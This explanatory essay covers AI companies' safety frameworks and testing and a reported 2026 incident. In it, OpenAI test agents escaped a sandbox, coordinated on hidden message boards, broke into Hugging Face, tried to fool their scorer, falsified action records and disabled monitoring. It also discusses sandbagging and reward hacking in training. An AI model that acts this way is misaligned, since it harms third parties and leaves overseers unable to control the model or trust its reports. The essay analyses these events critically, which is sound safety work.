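The company has also reworded its thresholds while developing new models. In February, its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons applied to a model that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert support. By July, in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the model had to substitute for scarce human expertise, so that a well-resourced team could do without one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model that greatly helped the team without replacing the specialist could have met the February threshold but not the later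 one. The later version is stricter in one respect, because it includes weapons about as damaging as Covid-19, whereas the February version concerned far more damaging ones. Anthropic made this change on 26 May, explaining that the new wording better matched the danger it had in mind.

Anthropic also revised the research threshold. Under the February version, a model reached it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Under the July version, the threshold is reached if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is probably causing progress to speed up dramatically. For the second test, Anthropic must see or expect progress at twice the earlier rate. A steady rate does not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. The company wants to detect AI research that speeds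 up further AI research, and it argues that a steady trend gives less reason to expect this.

That argument makes sense, but a threshold based on observed acceleration may be reached late. One of OpenAI's criteria for self-improvement is producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI calls this a "lagging indicator", because a company that waited for it would detect the acceleration only after it was under way. OpenAI therefore adds a leading indicator, an AI agent that is better than humans at research, and Anthropic allows itself to act on acceleration it expects but has not yet seen.

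### How hard the testers try

A model may fail a question that it could answer with better instructions, more attempts or the right tools. *Elicitation* means drawing out what the model can do. Testers might ask it to reason in steps, or let it answer many times and score only its best attempt, and someone who wanted a weapon would have good reason to try both methods.

In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason in steps. The omission was surprising, given how much reasoning in steps had improved GPT-3's answers. Anthropic thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low, and it began to keep track of such gaps.

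Anthropic's first policy gave testers specific instructions, such as using 1 per cent of a model's computing for elicitation. Since October 2024 the company has asked them to match the effort it expects from an adversary. This is a better aim, because a determined attacker does not work to a fixed budget. But it is harder for an outsider to check, because experts might disagree about how hard a terrorist would try, while anyone with the company's records could verify the 1 per cent.

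Good elicitation can still fail if the model recognises the test and behaves differently as a result. OpenAI calls a model's tendency to respond to a test significantly differently from how it performs under real conditions *sandbagging*. If a model sandbags, the company plans to find a testing method that overcomes it, or else to assume the highest level of ability that the evidence allows. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendations on sabotage but won't guarantee it, partly because AI may get better at detecting and manipulating tests.

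Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to recognise an emissions test, but an AI model could learn to recognise tests without its developer intending it. Tests tend to be tidier than real work, and a model trained on many examples may learn the difference. If its training rewards good behaviour mainly in situations that look like tests, it could learn to behave well mainly in those situations. Regulators could measure cars' emissions on the road. An AI company can similarly monitor how its model behaves outside tests, but by then people are already using it.

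### Which version of the model

The company must also choose which tools to connect to the model and which safeguards to leave on during a test. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks refers to a model with tools, so testing the model without them could miss the danger. Many companies also filter requests and answers. A test with the filters on shows roughly what a customer could get from the model, but a thief could run a stolen copy without them, so the company has to turn them off to test for that case.

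Only the unfiltered test makes sense for *open-weight* models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, because anyone can download and alter them. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* points out that users can easily remove the safeguards from such a model and that its maker cannot withdraw it after release.

A company may also use a model internally long before selling it. Anthropic's February policy covers an internal model in its regular reports only if the company decides that the model poses significant risks beyond those of its public models, or if it uses the model for large-scale research without human involvement. The company has 30 days to publish a discussion of a new internal model, counted from its own decision that the model qualifies.

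### Six months between tests

Anthropic originally tested its models at least every three months. In 2024 it completed one round of tests three days late. That October it lengthened the interval, requiring tests after six months' worth of improvements made after training or a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, a measure that combines computing power with better methods. It said the shorter interval had led its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

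How far models can go past a threshold before the next test depends on how fast they improve. Suppose an ability doubles every *T* months and tests are *D* months apart. If a company's models pass the threshold immediately after one test, they can improve for almost *D* months before the next. The ability doubles almost *D*/*T* times in that period, so it can exceed the threshold by a factor of up to 2^(*D*/*T*). With *T* = 4 and *D* = 6, this factor is 2^1.5, or about 2.8. If the models passed the threshold halfway between the tests, the factor would be about 1.7.

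| Doubling time | Tests 3 months apart | Tests 6 months apart |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The four-month figure is close to an illustrative example in Anthropic's July policy, in which computing grows threefold in a year and methods become three times as efficient. Together, these make a ninefold increase, or one doubling about every 3.8 months. The example describes what goes into a model rather than what the model can do. The calculation also assumes steady growth, but an ability may appear suddenly or hardly change for a year, and a model with 2.8 times the score is not necessarily 2.8 times as dangerous. The calculation is a worst case for a company that tests only at fixed intervals, whereas OpenAI, for example, tests its models during development and again before release.

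A company can allow for late detection by setting its warning threshold well below the level it considers dangerous. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold safety margin in the scale of the model. If scale grew ninefold a year, it would triple in six months, so the margin would have covered six months of growth. Anthropic dropped the fixed margin in 2024 because it did not think the science of testing could support a precise number. That was honest about the science, but a company still needs a margin, and the margin can be too small, as the operator's was at Basel.

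### The chance of missing the threshold

The calculation assumes that the next test will detect the danger. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, work out what happens when the test may miss it. They place dangers on a single scale, *y*, from mild to severe. A model's true level at time *t* is *y*ₜ, and the testers' estimate, *ŷ*, is the most severe danger that any of their tests detects. They assume that tests never detect a danger beyond the model's true level, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

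How far it falls short depends on the sensitivity of the tests, *r*. If *r* is the same at every level, the probability that the tests detect the crossing of a threshold *y*\* is

1 − exp(−*r*(*y*ₜ − *y*\*)).

When the model crosses the threshold, *y*ₜ equals *y*\* and the probability is zero. It rises only as the model moves further past the threshold. On average, the estimate lags behind the true value by 1/*r*, so halving the tests' sensitivity doubles this lag.

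We can combine this with the timing calculation by measuring danger in doublings. A model whose ability doubles every four months may be 1.5 doublings past the threshold after six months. With an illustrative sensitivity of 1 per doubling, the next test would have a 78 per cent chance of detecting this. With half that sensitivity, the chance would be 53 per cent. If the test misses it, the company carries on until the following test, by which time the model's ability may exceed 2.8 times the threshold.

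Bova and colleagues distinguish two ways testing can fail. Testers may underestimate how dangerous a model is, or notice too late that it has crossed a threshold. They recommend dividing effort between tests for severe dangers and tests close to what current models can do. Testers who prepared only for current models would have no tests ready for later ones.

The model simplifies a great deal. Real dangers do not fall neatly on one scale, and Bova and colleagues accept that sensitivity is hard to estimate. They also leave out false alarms, which matter in biology, where an AI model can pass the quick tests without being clearly dangerous. A company that responded to every such result would often delay a safe product, but it might miss the real danger if it discounted these results.

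### Astra

OpenAI's handling of its model GPT-6 Astra shows how quickly a company can move from a warning to a release. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments.

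On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. OpenAI had run more tests by 1 September, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra, given the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model that OpenAI had placed at this level. The company began releasing it on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

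Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet its Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself. A group of its senior staff recommends safeguards, its leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of its board oversees the decision. A model that reaches either level can therefore still be released if it meets the added requirements.

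OpenAI deserves credit for telling the public within a day of reaching an uncertain and awkward conclusion, and before the model was on sale. FirstEnergy, by contrast, gave its regulator false information while it argued for a later inspection. But OpenAI also defined the danger, judged the evidence and chose the release date. An outsider who thought four weeks was too short for the new safeguards would have had to persuade the company.

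### What gets published

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a *Risk Report* that sets out its test results, safeguards and reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the remaining risk. The schedule applies to the reports, not the tests. If the company releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publicly explain how that model changes the analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough, then inform the board and a trust that helps oversee the company.

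The company may remove material from the public version to protect trade secrets, privacy or public safety, or to obey the law. In February it promised to share the complete report with all staff who had ordinary security clearance. In July it reduced this to at least 200 employees, because the company was growing and some information was very sensitive. Leaving out details that could help a terrorist is sensible, but a reader can't always tell whether a passage was removed because it was dangerous or because it would embarrass the company.

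Outside reviewers could tell, since they see almost everything. Anthropic's rules for choosing them address the weakness the economists found in Gujarat. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their income should not depend entirely on work for AI companies. They may publish criticism. However, Anthropic selects them. Since April, the trust has had the power to approve its choice and to request a review. The policy requires a review only when a report both covers a model that could dramatically speed up AI research and leaves out important information. In February, the company said none of its models had yet reached that point, though it was already trying out such reviews.

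DeepSeek published no safety test results when it released its V3.2 model late in 2025. Transformer found no mention of safety tests in the document accompanying the model, though DeepSeek described the model's performance as close to that of the best American models. DeepSeek may have run tests and kept the results private, and Transformer thought the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. But nobody outside the company could know whether DeepSeek had checked, and if a later test had gone badly, DeepSeek could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

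### Stop rules that depend on rivals

As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic's first policy promised to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The February 2026 version replaced this with narrower promises. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors, but only while it believes its lead is significant. It will also delay if all the competitors with such models have strong safeguards and Anthropic's safeguards are weaker. In other cases it may pause but does not promise to, a point it made more explicit in April.

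Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if one careful company stopped while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence over safety. It adds that a single company might be unable to implement some of the old policy's safeguards alone. For instance, a company would probably need a government's help to protect a model against the most capable governments.

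This argument has some merit. NAM had no competitor that could extract the Groningen gas if it stopped, so the Dutch state could end the hazard by closing one field. An AI company that stops reduces its own contribution to the hazard, but perhaps little else. But if every company makes the same argument about the others, none will stop. Anthropic also weakened its promise in advance, acknowledging in February that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

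OpenAI had added a similar clause in April 2025 that allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In the post announcing the clause, OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

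The conditions do restrain OpenAI, especially the promise to tell the public, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met them. Provisions of this type let a developer lower its safeguards after a rival has crossed a threshold without such safeguards. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that companies should announce in advance how they would respond to one another, but that these responses should strengthen commitments rather than relax them.

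Kamp had no written rule that tied Groningen's output to earthquakes, so people who wanted a cut could not point to a commitment he had broken. AI companies have written rules, but the promise to stop has come to depend partly on what a company believes about its competitors. Anthropic concedes that it will often not know enough to tell which of its scenarios applies.

### Low marks for the frameworks

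In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and grouped them into four areas: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and assigning responsibility for them within the company. They scored each company on every criterion, giving 780 scores in all, and quoted the passages that supported each score.

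Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. So unrealistic criteria cannot fully explain the low scores, although even the combined best practices fell well short of the examiners' standard.

The gap between the combined best practice and the median was widest in how companies organise responsibility, with scores of 75 and 20 per cent. Only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. This should be the easiest area to improve, because companies can copy arrangements from other industries without waiting for better science. Analysing the risks is harder, and the combined best practice scored only 39 per cent for it.

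Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. Many used phrases such as "as appropriate" for important decisions like pausing development, and it was often unclear who could make or veto these decisions. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation. They warned that companies that measure their risk against their competitors' could lower their standards together.

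Stelling and colleagues based these grades on what companies had written down, not on what they did. They acknowledge that the scoring involved judgement and that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Their standard came from an earlier framework by Siméon Campos and others, and Campos also co-wrote the study. The results do not cover Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, which dropped the old promise to pause but added regular reports and outside review.

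### The companies' side

AI companies have good reasons to do much of their own testing. As Shevlane and colleagues pointed out, they know their models better than outsiders do. They can also test versions without safeguards, and they have enough computing power to run difficult tests many times. If a result worries them, they can act on it the same day.

Some companies also publish unfavorable results about themselves. Anthropic disclosed that its tests were three days late and lacked basic techniques, which outsiders could not easily have discovered. OpenAI announced its suspicions about Astra when it could have waited for better evidence. In May 2025, Anthropic began using stronger safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, although it could not confirm that its models had passed the threshold. The Dutch minister, facing similar uncertainty, ordered more studies and allowed extraction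 to continue.

None of this shows how complete the disclosures are. A company that reports failures may be reporting all of them or only the ones it can explain. It also gains from a reputation for candour as long as customers and governments reward it.

### Does commercial pressure change the results?

AI companies document some of the pressures on their safety work. Both Anthropic and OpenAI let their competitors' behaviour affect which safeguards they require. Anthropic writes that its safety goals can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". OpenAI explained in 2025 that it was releasing better models more often and therefore needed tests that could keep up, with more thorough checks from time to time.

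Other claims go further than the evidence. Williams and Scurrell write that companies design their tests to confirm that a product is ready for launch rather than to find as many failures as possible. Mengesha argues that companies resist precise triggers because vague ones leave them more room to bargain with regulators and respond to competitors. Both accounts of the incentives are plausible, but neither work shows a company changing a particular test for money. Anthropic gave technical reasons for testing less often and for rewording its thresholds. Those changes also suited a company that wanted to release models quickly, which is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove a motive.

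*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to study how developers respond to published tests. The simulated companies learned which investments raised their scores fastest, and the gap between scores and what customers experienced grew. Keeping the test questions secret reduced this gap on most tests but widened it on a few. The study concerns general tests of quality rather than tests for danger, and Dave and colleagues present its results as ideas for other researchers to check.

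The economists in Gujarat could test their suspicions because they sent a second team to measure the same chimneys. An outside team could do the same for AI by repeating a random sample of a company's danger tests on the same version of the model, with as much computing power and as few safeguards as the company used. If the company's scores were consistently lower than the outside team's, the company would need to explain why. At present, an outside team can begin this comparison before a release only if the company gives it the model.

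## AI tests that reached real systems in 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, agents running on those models broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An *agent* is a model with tools, such as a command line, that works through a long task on its own. Most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so the test itself exposed other people to the hazard. Outsiders usually need a developer's consent to find out what an unreleased model can do, but Hugging Face found out through the break-in.

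### A test with the safeguards off

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a test called ExploitGym. Each agent receives a piece of software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to break in. It proves success by retrieving hidden data, called a flag. The agents worked in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet, but they could use an internal service to install software packages.

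OpenAI had removed the filters that stop customers from using its models for cyberattacks. It wanted to find the limits of what the models could do, which it could not have done with the filters on. The planners of the Castle Bravo nuclear test made a similar choice when they accepted more fallout to get better measurements.

But OpenAI had also left out the automatic reviewer that checks what agents do in its products. When it later ran the reviewer on records from the incident, the reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions. A reviewer that only raises an alarm doesn't make a model worse at hacking, so OpenAI could probably have kept one running without distorting the measurement. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could make agents more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure. That finding is harder to use in a test because someone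 who stole a model would leave the instructions out.

Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, because nobody could break into the software through the flaw in question. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task.

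Starting on 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. But roughly 1,200 came to share an improvised message board inside the software service, where they had left more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They used login details that Hugging Face's users had accidentally made public, along with flaws in the company's systems. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private collections of code.

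### What OpenAI knew, and when

The dates below come from OpenAI's report, except for the day Hugging Face cut off the agents, which comes from the blogger Dubach's account of Hugging Face's timeline.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the start of the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the software service, and around this time an OpenAI team notices forbidden internet use and messages between agents | −46 |
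| 27 June | An alarm leads OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue | −14 |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of the software service, and take it offline | −6 |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | −4 |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems | 0 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | 5 |
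| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack with its own tests | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part in the attack | 10 |

People at OpenAI had therefore seen parts of the pattern three times before anyone outside was seriously harmed. The alarm in June was the clearest missed opportunity. Responders found that agents were using the software service as a message board and a way into the rest of the network, but the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. A week later, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

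Barry Turner's theory of disasters fits the second of these failures better than the first. Information that stays with a few responders and never reaches their leaders is typical of the incubation period he describes. In June, however, the responders recognised a warning sign and decided they could tolerate it.

The decision to resume on 7 July is easier to defend. By then OpenAI had rebuilt the service, removed the login that all the agents shared, blocked the routes it knew about and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The agents then found another, previously unknown flaw and were back on the internet early on 8 July. OpenAI had repaired the route without addressing the agents' tendency to look for routes, much as the red light at Pohang had ended one injection but not the project.

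OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI has since begun to write down which kinds of behaviour staff must report to their superiors, how severe each kind is, and who may pause or end a test. These amount to thresholds and a stop rule for the tests themselves. The company already had thresholds for what a test might reveal about a model, but in June the decision to continue a test seems to have rested largely on the judgement of whoever was on call.

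### Hugging Face noticed first

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* describes how Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it, though it could tell that an autonomous AI agent had carried it out. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police. The day after the public announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

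On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised a different alarm, because agents were by then breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The responders saw no connection with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and the address of OpenAI's software service appeared in its records.

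OpenAI made the connection nine days after the intrusion began and a week after Hugging Face had ended it, and told the public one day later. Nearly all the delay came before OpenAI realised what had happened, so a rule requiring prompt disclosure after discovery would have saved little time.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states in its opening pages that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it. OpenAI's report describes a slightly different sequence, in which OpenAI raised its own alarm on 19 July and then approached Hugging Face. But the alarm concerned different activity, and the two companies established the link by comparing evidence. If Hugging Face had noticed nothing, OpenAI would have had stolen credentials but no report from the victim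 to match them with.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion independently, without needing OpenAI's permission or data. Like the distant stations that recorded the Rainier test, it could not identify the source of what it had detected. The harm was already under way by then, so this kind of detection is a poor substitute for an early warning. The agents also happened to attack a technology company whose staff could recognise an intrusion by AI, which a school or a small hospital might have taken much longer to do.

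The other known cases took longer to become public. California alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government site among the admissions that followed the news about Hugging Face, so the public learned of it at least three weeks after it happened.

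In July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the production systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. One of the models had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, la California fa causa*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the disclosure to 30 July and reports that the tests, which were misconfigured, went back to April. If the first break-in happened in April, the public learned of it at least 91 days later.

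### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI and METR explain the attack slightly differently. OpenAI reports that agents went to Hugging Face because it might hold the solutions to their tasks. METR's team concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

The agents had little need for the answers, because within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could have produced the right flag for any task. But in their *chain of thought*, the text that a model writes as it works and that developers can read, the agents repeatedly assumed that the scorer would reject a flag unless the record showed a proper break-in. They therefore spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer or alter the record, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. METR understands that OpenAI had not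 set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks for impossible tasks.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If agents attack other companies to find answers, a developer can store the answers more securely. If they attack to learn about the scorer, the incentive remains as long as a test has a scorer and some tasks an agent can't complete honestly.

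The incident also damaged the record of the test. METR estimates that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, agents had falsified the record of some of their actions by making one command appear in place of another. All the examples it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but a successful falsification would be hard to find. Earthquake monitoring doesn't have this problem, because although a seismometer can give a bad reading, an earthquake can't alter the record afterwards.

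Some of this behaviour came from training. OpenAI found that cheating had increased over the training runs that led to the incident. In one run, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software found a way to copy the original, and the training process rewarded the agent for doing so. OpenAI's staff appear to have accidentally encouraged cheating by rewarding results without noticing how the agents obtained them.

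OpenAI calls the incident an outlier and attributes it to impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages that led other agents astray. That is a fair description of the attack's scale, but it fits the underlying behaviour less well, since several OpenAI researchers told METR's team that these models had tended to build unauthorised message boards since at least May.

### Six days at OpenAI

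At OpenAI's invitation, METR examined the incident in the most detailed outside inquiry into a failed AI test so far. Three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They interviewed nine researchers in some depth and received the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They had only about 285 transcripts on the first two visits. After they pointed out the gap, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set, and they revised and expanded their findings.

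METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it values at about $400,000. Three people could not read all the text in six days, so the team relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the team did not catch for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an analysis played down behaviour that the team considered plainly malicious and deceptive. METR noticed no lies but could not rule them out. Investigators of volcanoes and reactors have never had to consider whether the hazard itself was deceiving them.

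OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first signs in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI and METR also agreed to exclude how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the safeguards had been adequate, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. OpenAI added the question of whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour. METR's team could not run the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident.

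OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public from METR's report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, although METR's private report contained more than a hundred. In return, METR could state at the top of its report whether the cuts affected its conclusions. It wrote that they did not, apart from the cuts it described. This is a useful safeguard for readers, who cannot see what was removed.

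METR needs good relations with AI companies, and its staff knew while they were writing that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They acknowledge that this pressure, which no contract could remove, influenced their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. Pollution auditors in Gujarat had more to lose from an unwelcome report, since their clients paid them, but an evaluator like METR can depend on a company for access even without taking its money.

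METR had already proposed a more ambitious inquiry, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would address the causes. METR thought a full investigation might take weeks or months, and suggested that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The August inquiry was the narrower kind.

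A reader commenting under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the version of METR's report on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for imposing such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted a neutral body with the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, or, failing that, a law requiring companies to submit to an inquiry after any incident above a certain severity. The criticism is reasonable, but the voluntary inquiry had the advantage of starting early. OpenAI gave the team access eight days after announcing its part in the attack, while its own staff were still working out what had happened.

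### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

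The state argues that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable because OpenAI knew that its models could be dangerous, removed their safeguards and tested them in an environment with known weaknesses. It also says OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. Much of this agrees with OpenAI's own report, but the state adds a motive. Bonta blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". OpenAI's dates, particularly the two days between the discovery on 5 July and the resumption of tests, are consistent with that motive, but also with engineers sincerely believing they had fixed the fault. Internal messages would probably be needed to determine which explanation is right.

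TheWrap reports the allegation that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI reported these cases to the attorney general's office, and they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. TecnoAndroid adds that, according to the state, OpenAI had made only 27 of them public. If so, the public had not heard of about two-thirds of the cases by November, and no disclosure delay can be calculated for those.

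The state also complains about how OpenAI answered its questions. The attorney general's office served a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's claim that OpenAI replied with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. In August, OpenAI had given METR more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. A company may reasonably be more open with invited researchers than with a prosecutor who might sue. Still, the attorney general's office may have seen less of the evidence than METR, which has no legal power.

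OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he points to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognising agents that depart from the company's instructions. He also says OpenAI has engaged constructively with the attorney general and will continue to. Anthropic's disclosure supports his point that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. It doesn't rebut the charge that OpenAI resumed its tests too soon, because other companies' accidents don't change what OpenAI knew in July.

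The two claims in this case rest on laws that are older and more general than SB-53, California's law on AI safety frameworks. One forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other allows the state to act against a *public nuisance*, something that harms a whole community or a large number of people. The state wants OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each of the two named defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, about the value of the free computing that METR used in six days. The court might count violations differently. An order to change how OpenAI runs its tests would probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

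California has something to lose by suing. The state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a finding cited by the Los Angeles Times. Budget projections indicate that the money helped turn a deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. The Dutch state had a comparable interest in the gas under Groningen, and its ministers protected the revenue for decades. California's attorney general, by contrast, went to court about four months after the attack.

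The case has moved little since then. Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, six days after filing, and said that OpenAI "disregarded red flags" (Reuters, *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*).

### Evaluators inside the company

While the state was investigating, the companies promised to accept more outside scrutiny. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). On 29 September both companies joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and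 unenforceable in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

OpenAI announced its first agreements in the same week as California's lawsuit. It presents them partly as a way to keep its promise under the accord to accept independent assessments of its safety controls. ITPro describes what each of the four organisations will do.

Apollo Research will examine selected models, some unreleased, to find out whether they could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. It will have access to training data, behaviour OpenAI has already flagged, and records of the company's interventions. METR will assess OpenAI's largest run of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. One assessment will cover the model's behaviour and another the company's monitoring. Transluce will look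 for gaps in the behaviour tests that OpenAI runs after training. Goodfire's researchers will work at OpenAI and analyse models during training. They will publish findings, but their main readers will be OpenAI's staff.

In August, METR examined the records of an incident that was already over. Under the new agreements, evaluators may see a fault while the model is still in training, and they can investigate the questions about training and monitoring that the August inquiry had to leave out.

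| | METR's inquiry, August | The four agreements, November |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluators | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who paid | METR took no fee, but used about $400,000 of free computing | Not reported by ITPro |
| Access | Transcripts, the message board and staff, but not the main model | According to need: versions of models, source code, data, monitoring systems and staff |
| Who may publish | METR, after OpenAI's redactions | Reports will follow, but ITPro gives no terms for redaction |
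| Who could order a stop | OpenAI | No power for evaluators reported by ITPro |

Outside assessors' access has improved far more than their independence. OpenAI still chooses the assessors and what each will study, whereas factories in Gujarat could not choose their auditors under the new terms there. Dividing the work among four organisations makes some sense because they have different skills, but it makes them unlikely to check each other's results. If two of them assessed the same model separately, readers could see how much the results depended on the assessor.

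An outside evaluator can also contribute to an incident. ITPro has traced "misconfigurations" behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to Irregular, a firm that tests AI models. A developer that outsources a dangerous test still needs to know that the sandbox works.

METR's assessment of monitoring may be the most useful of the new projects. According to Johnson, organisations such as METR have testified to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them. California's lawsuit notes that OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alarms and switch off monitoring. The equivalent on a volcano would be magma cutting the cable to the observatory. An evaluator who examined only the model's test scores would miss this ability.

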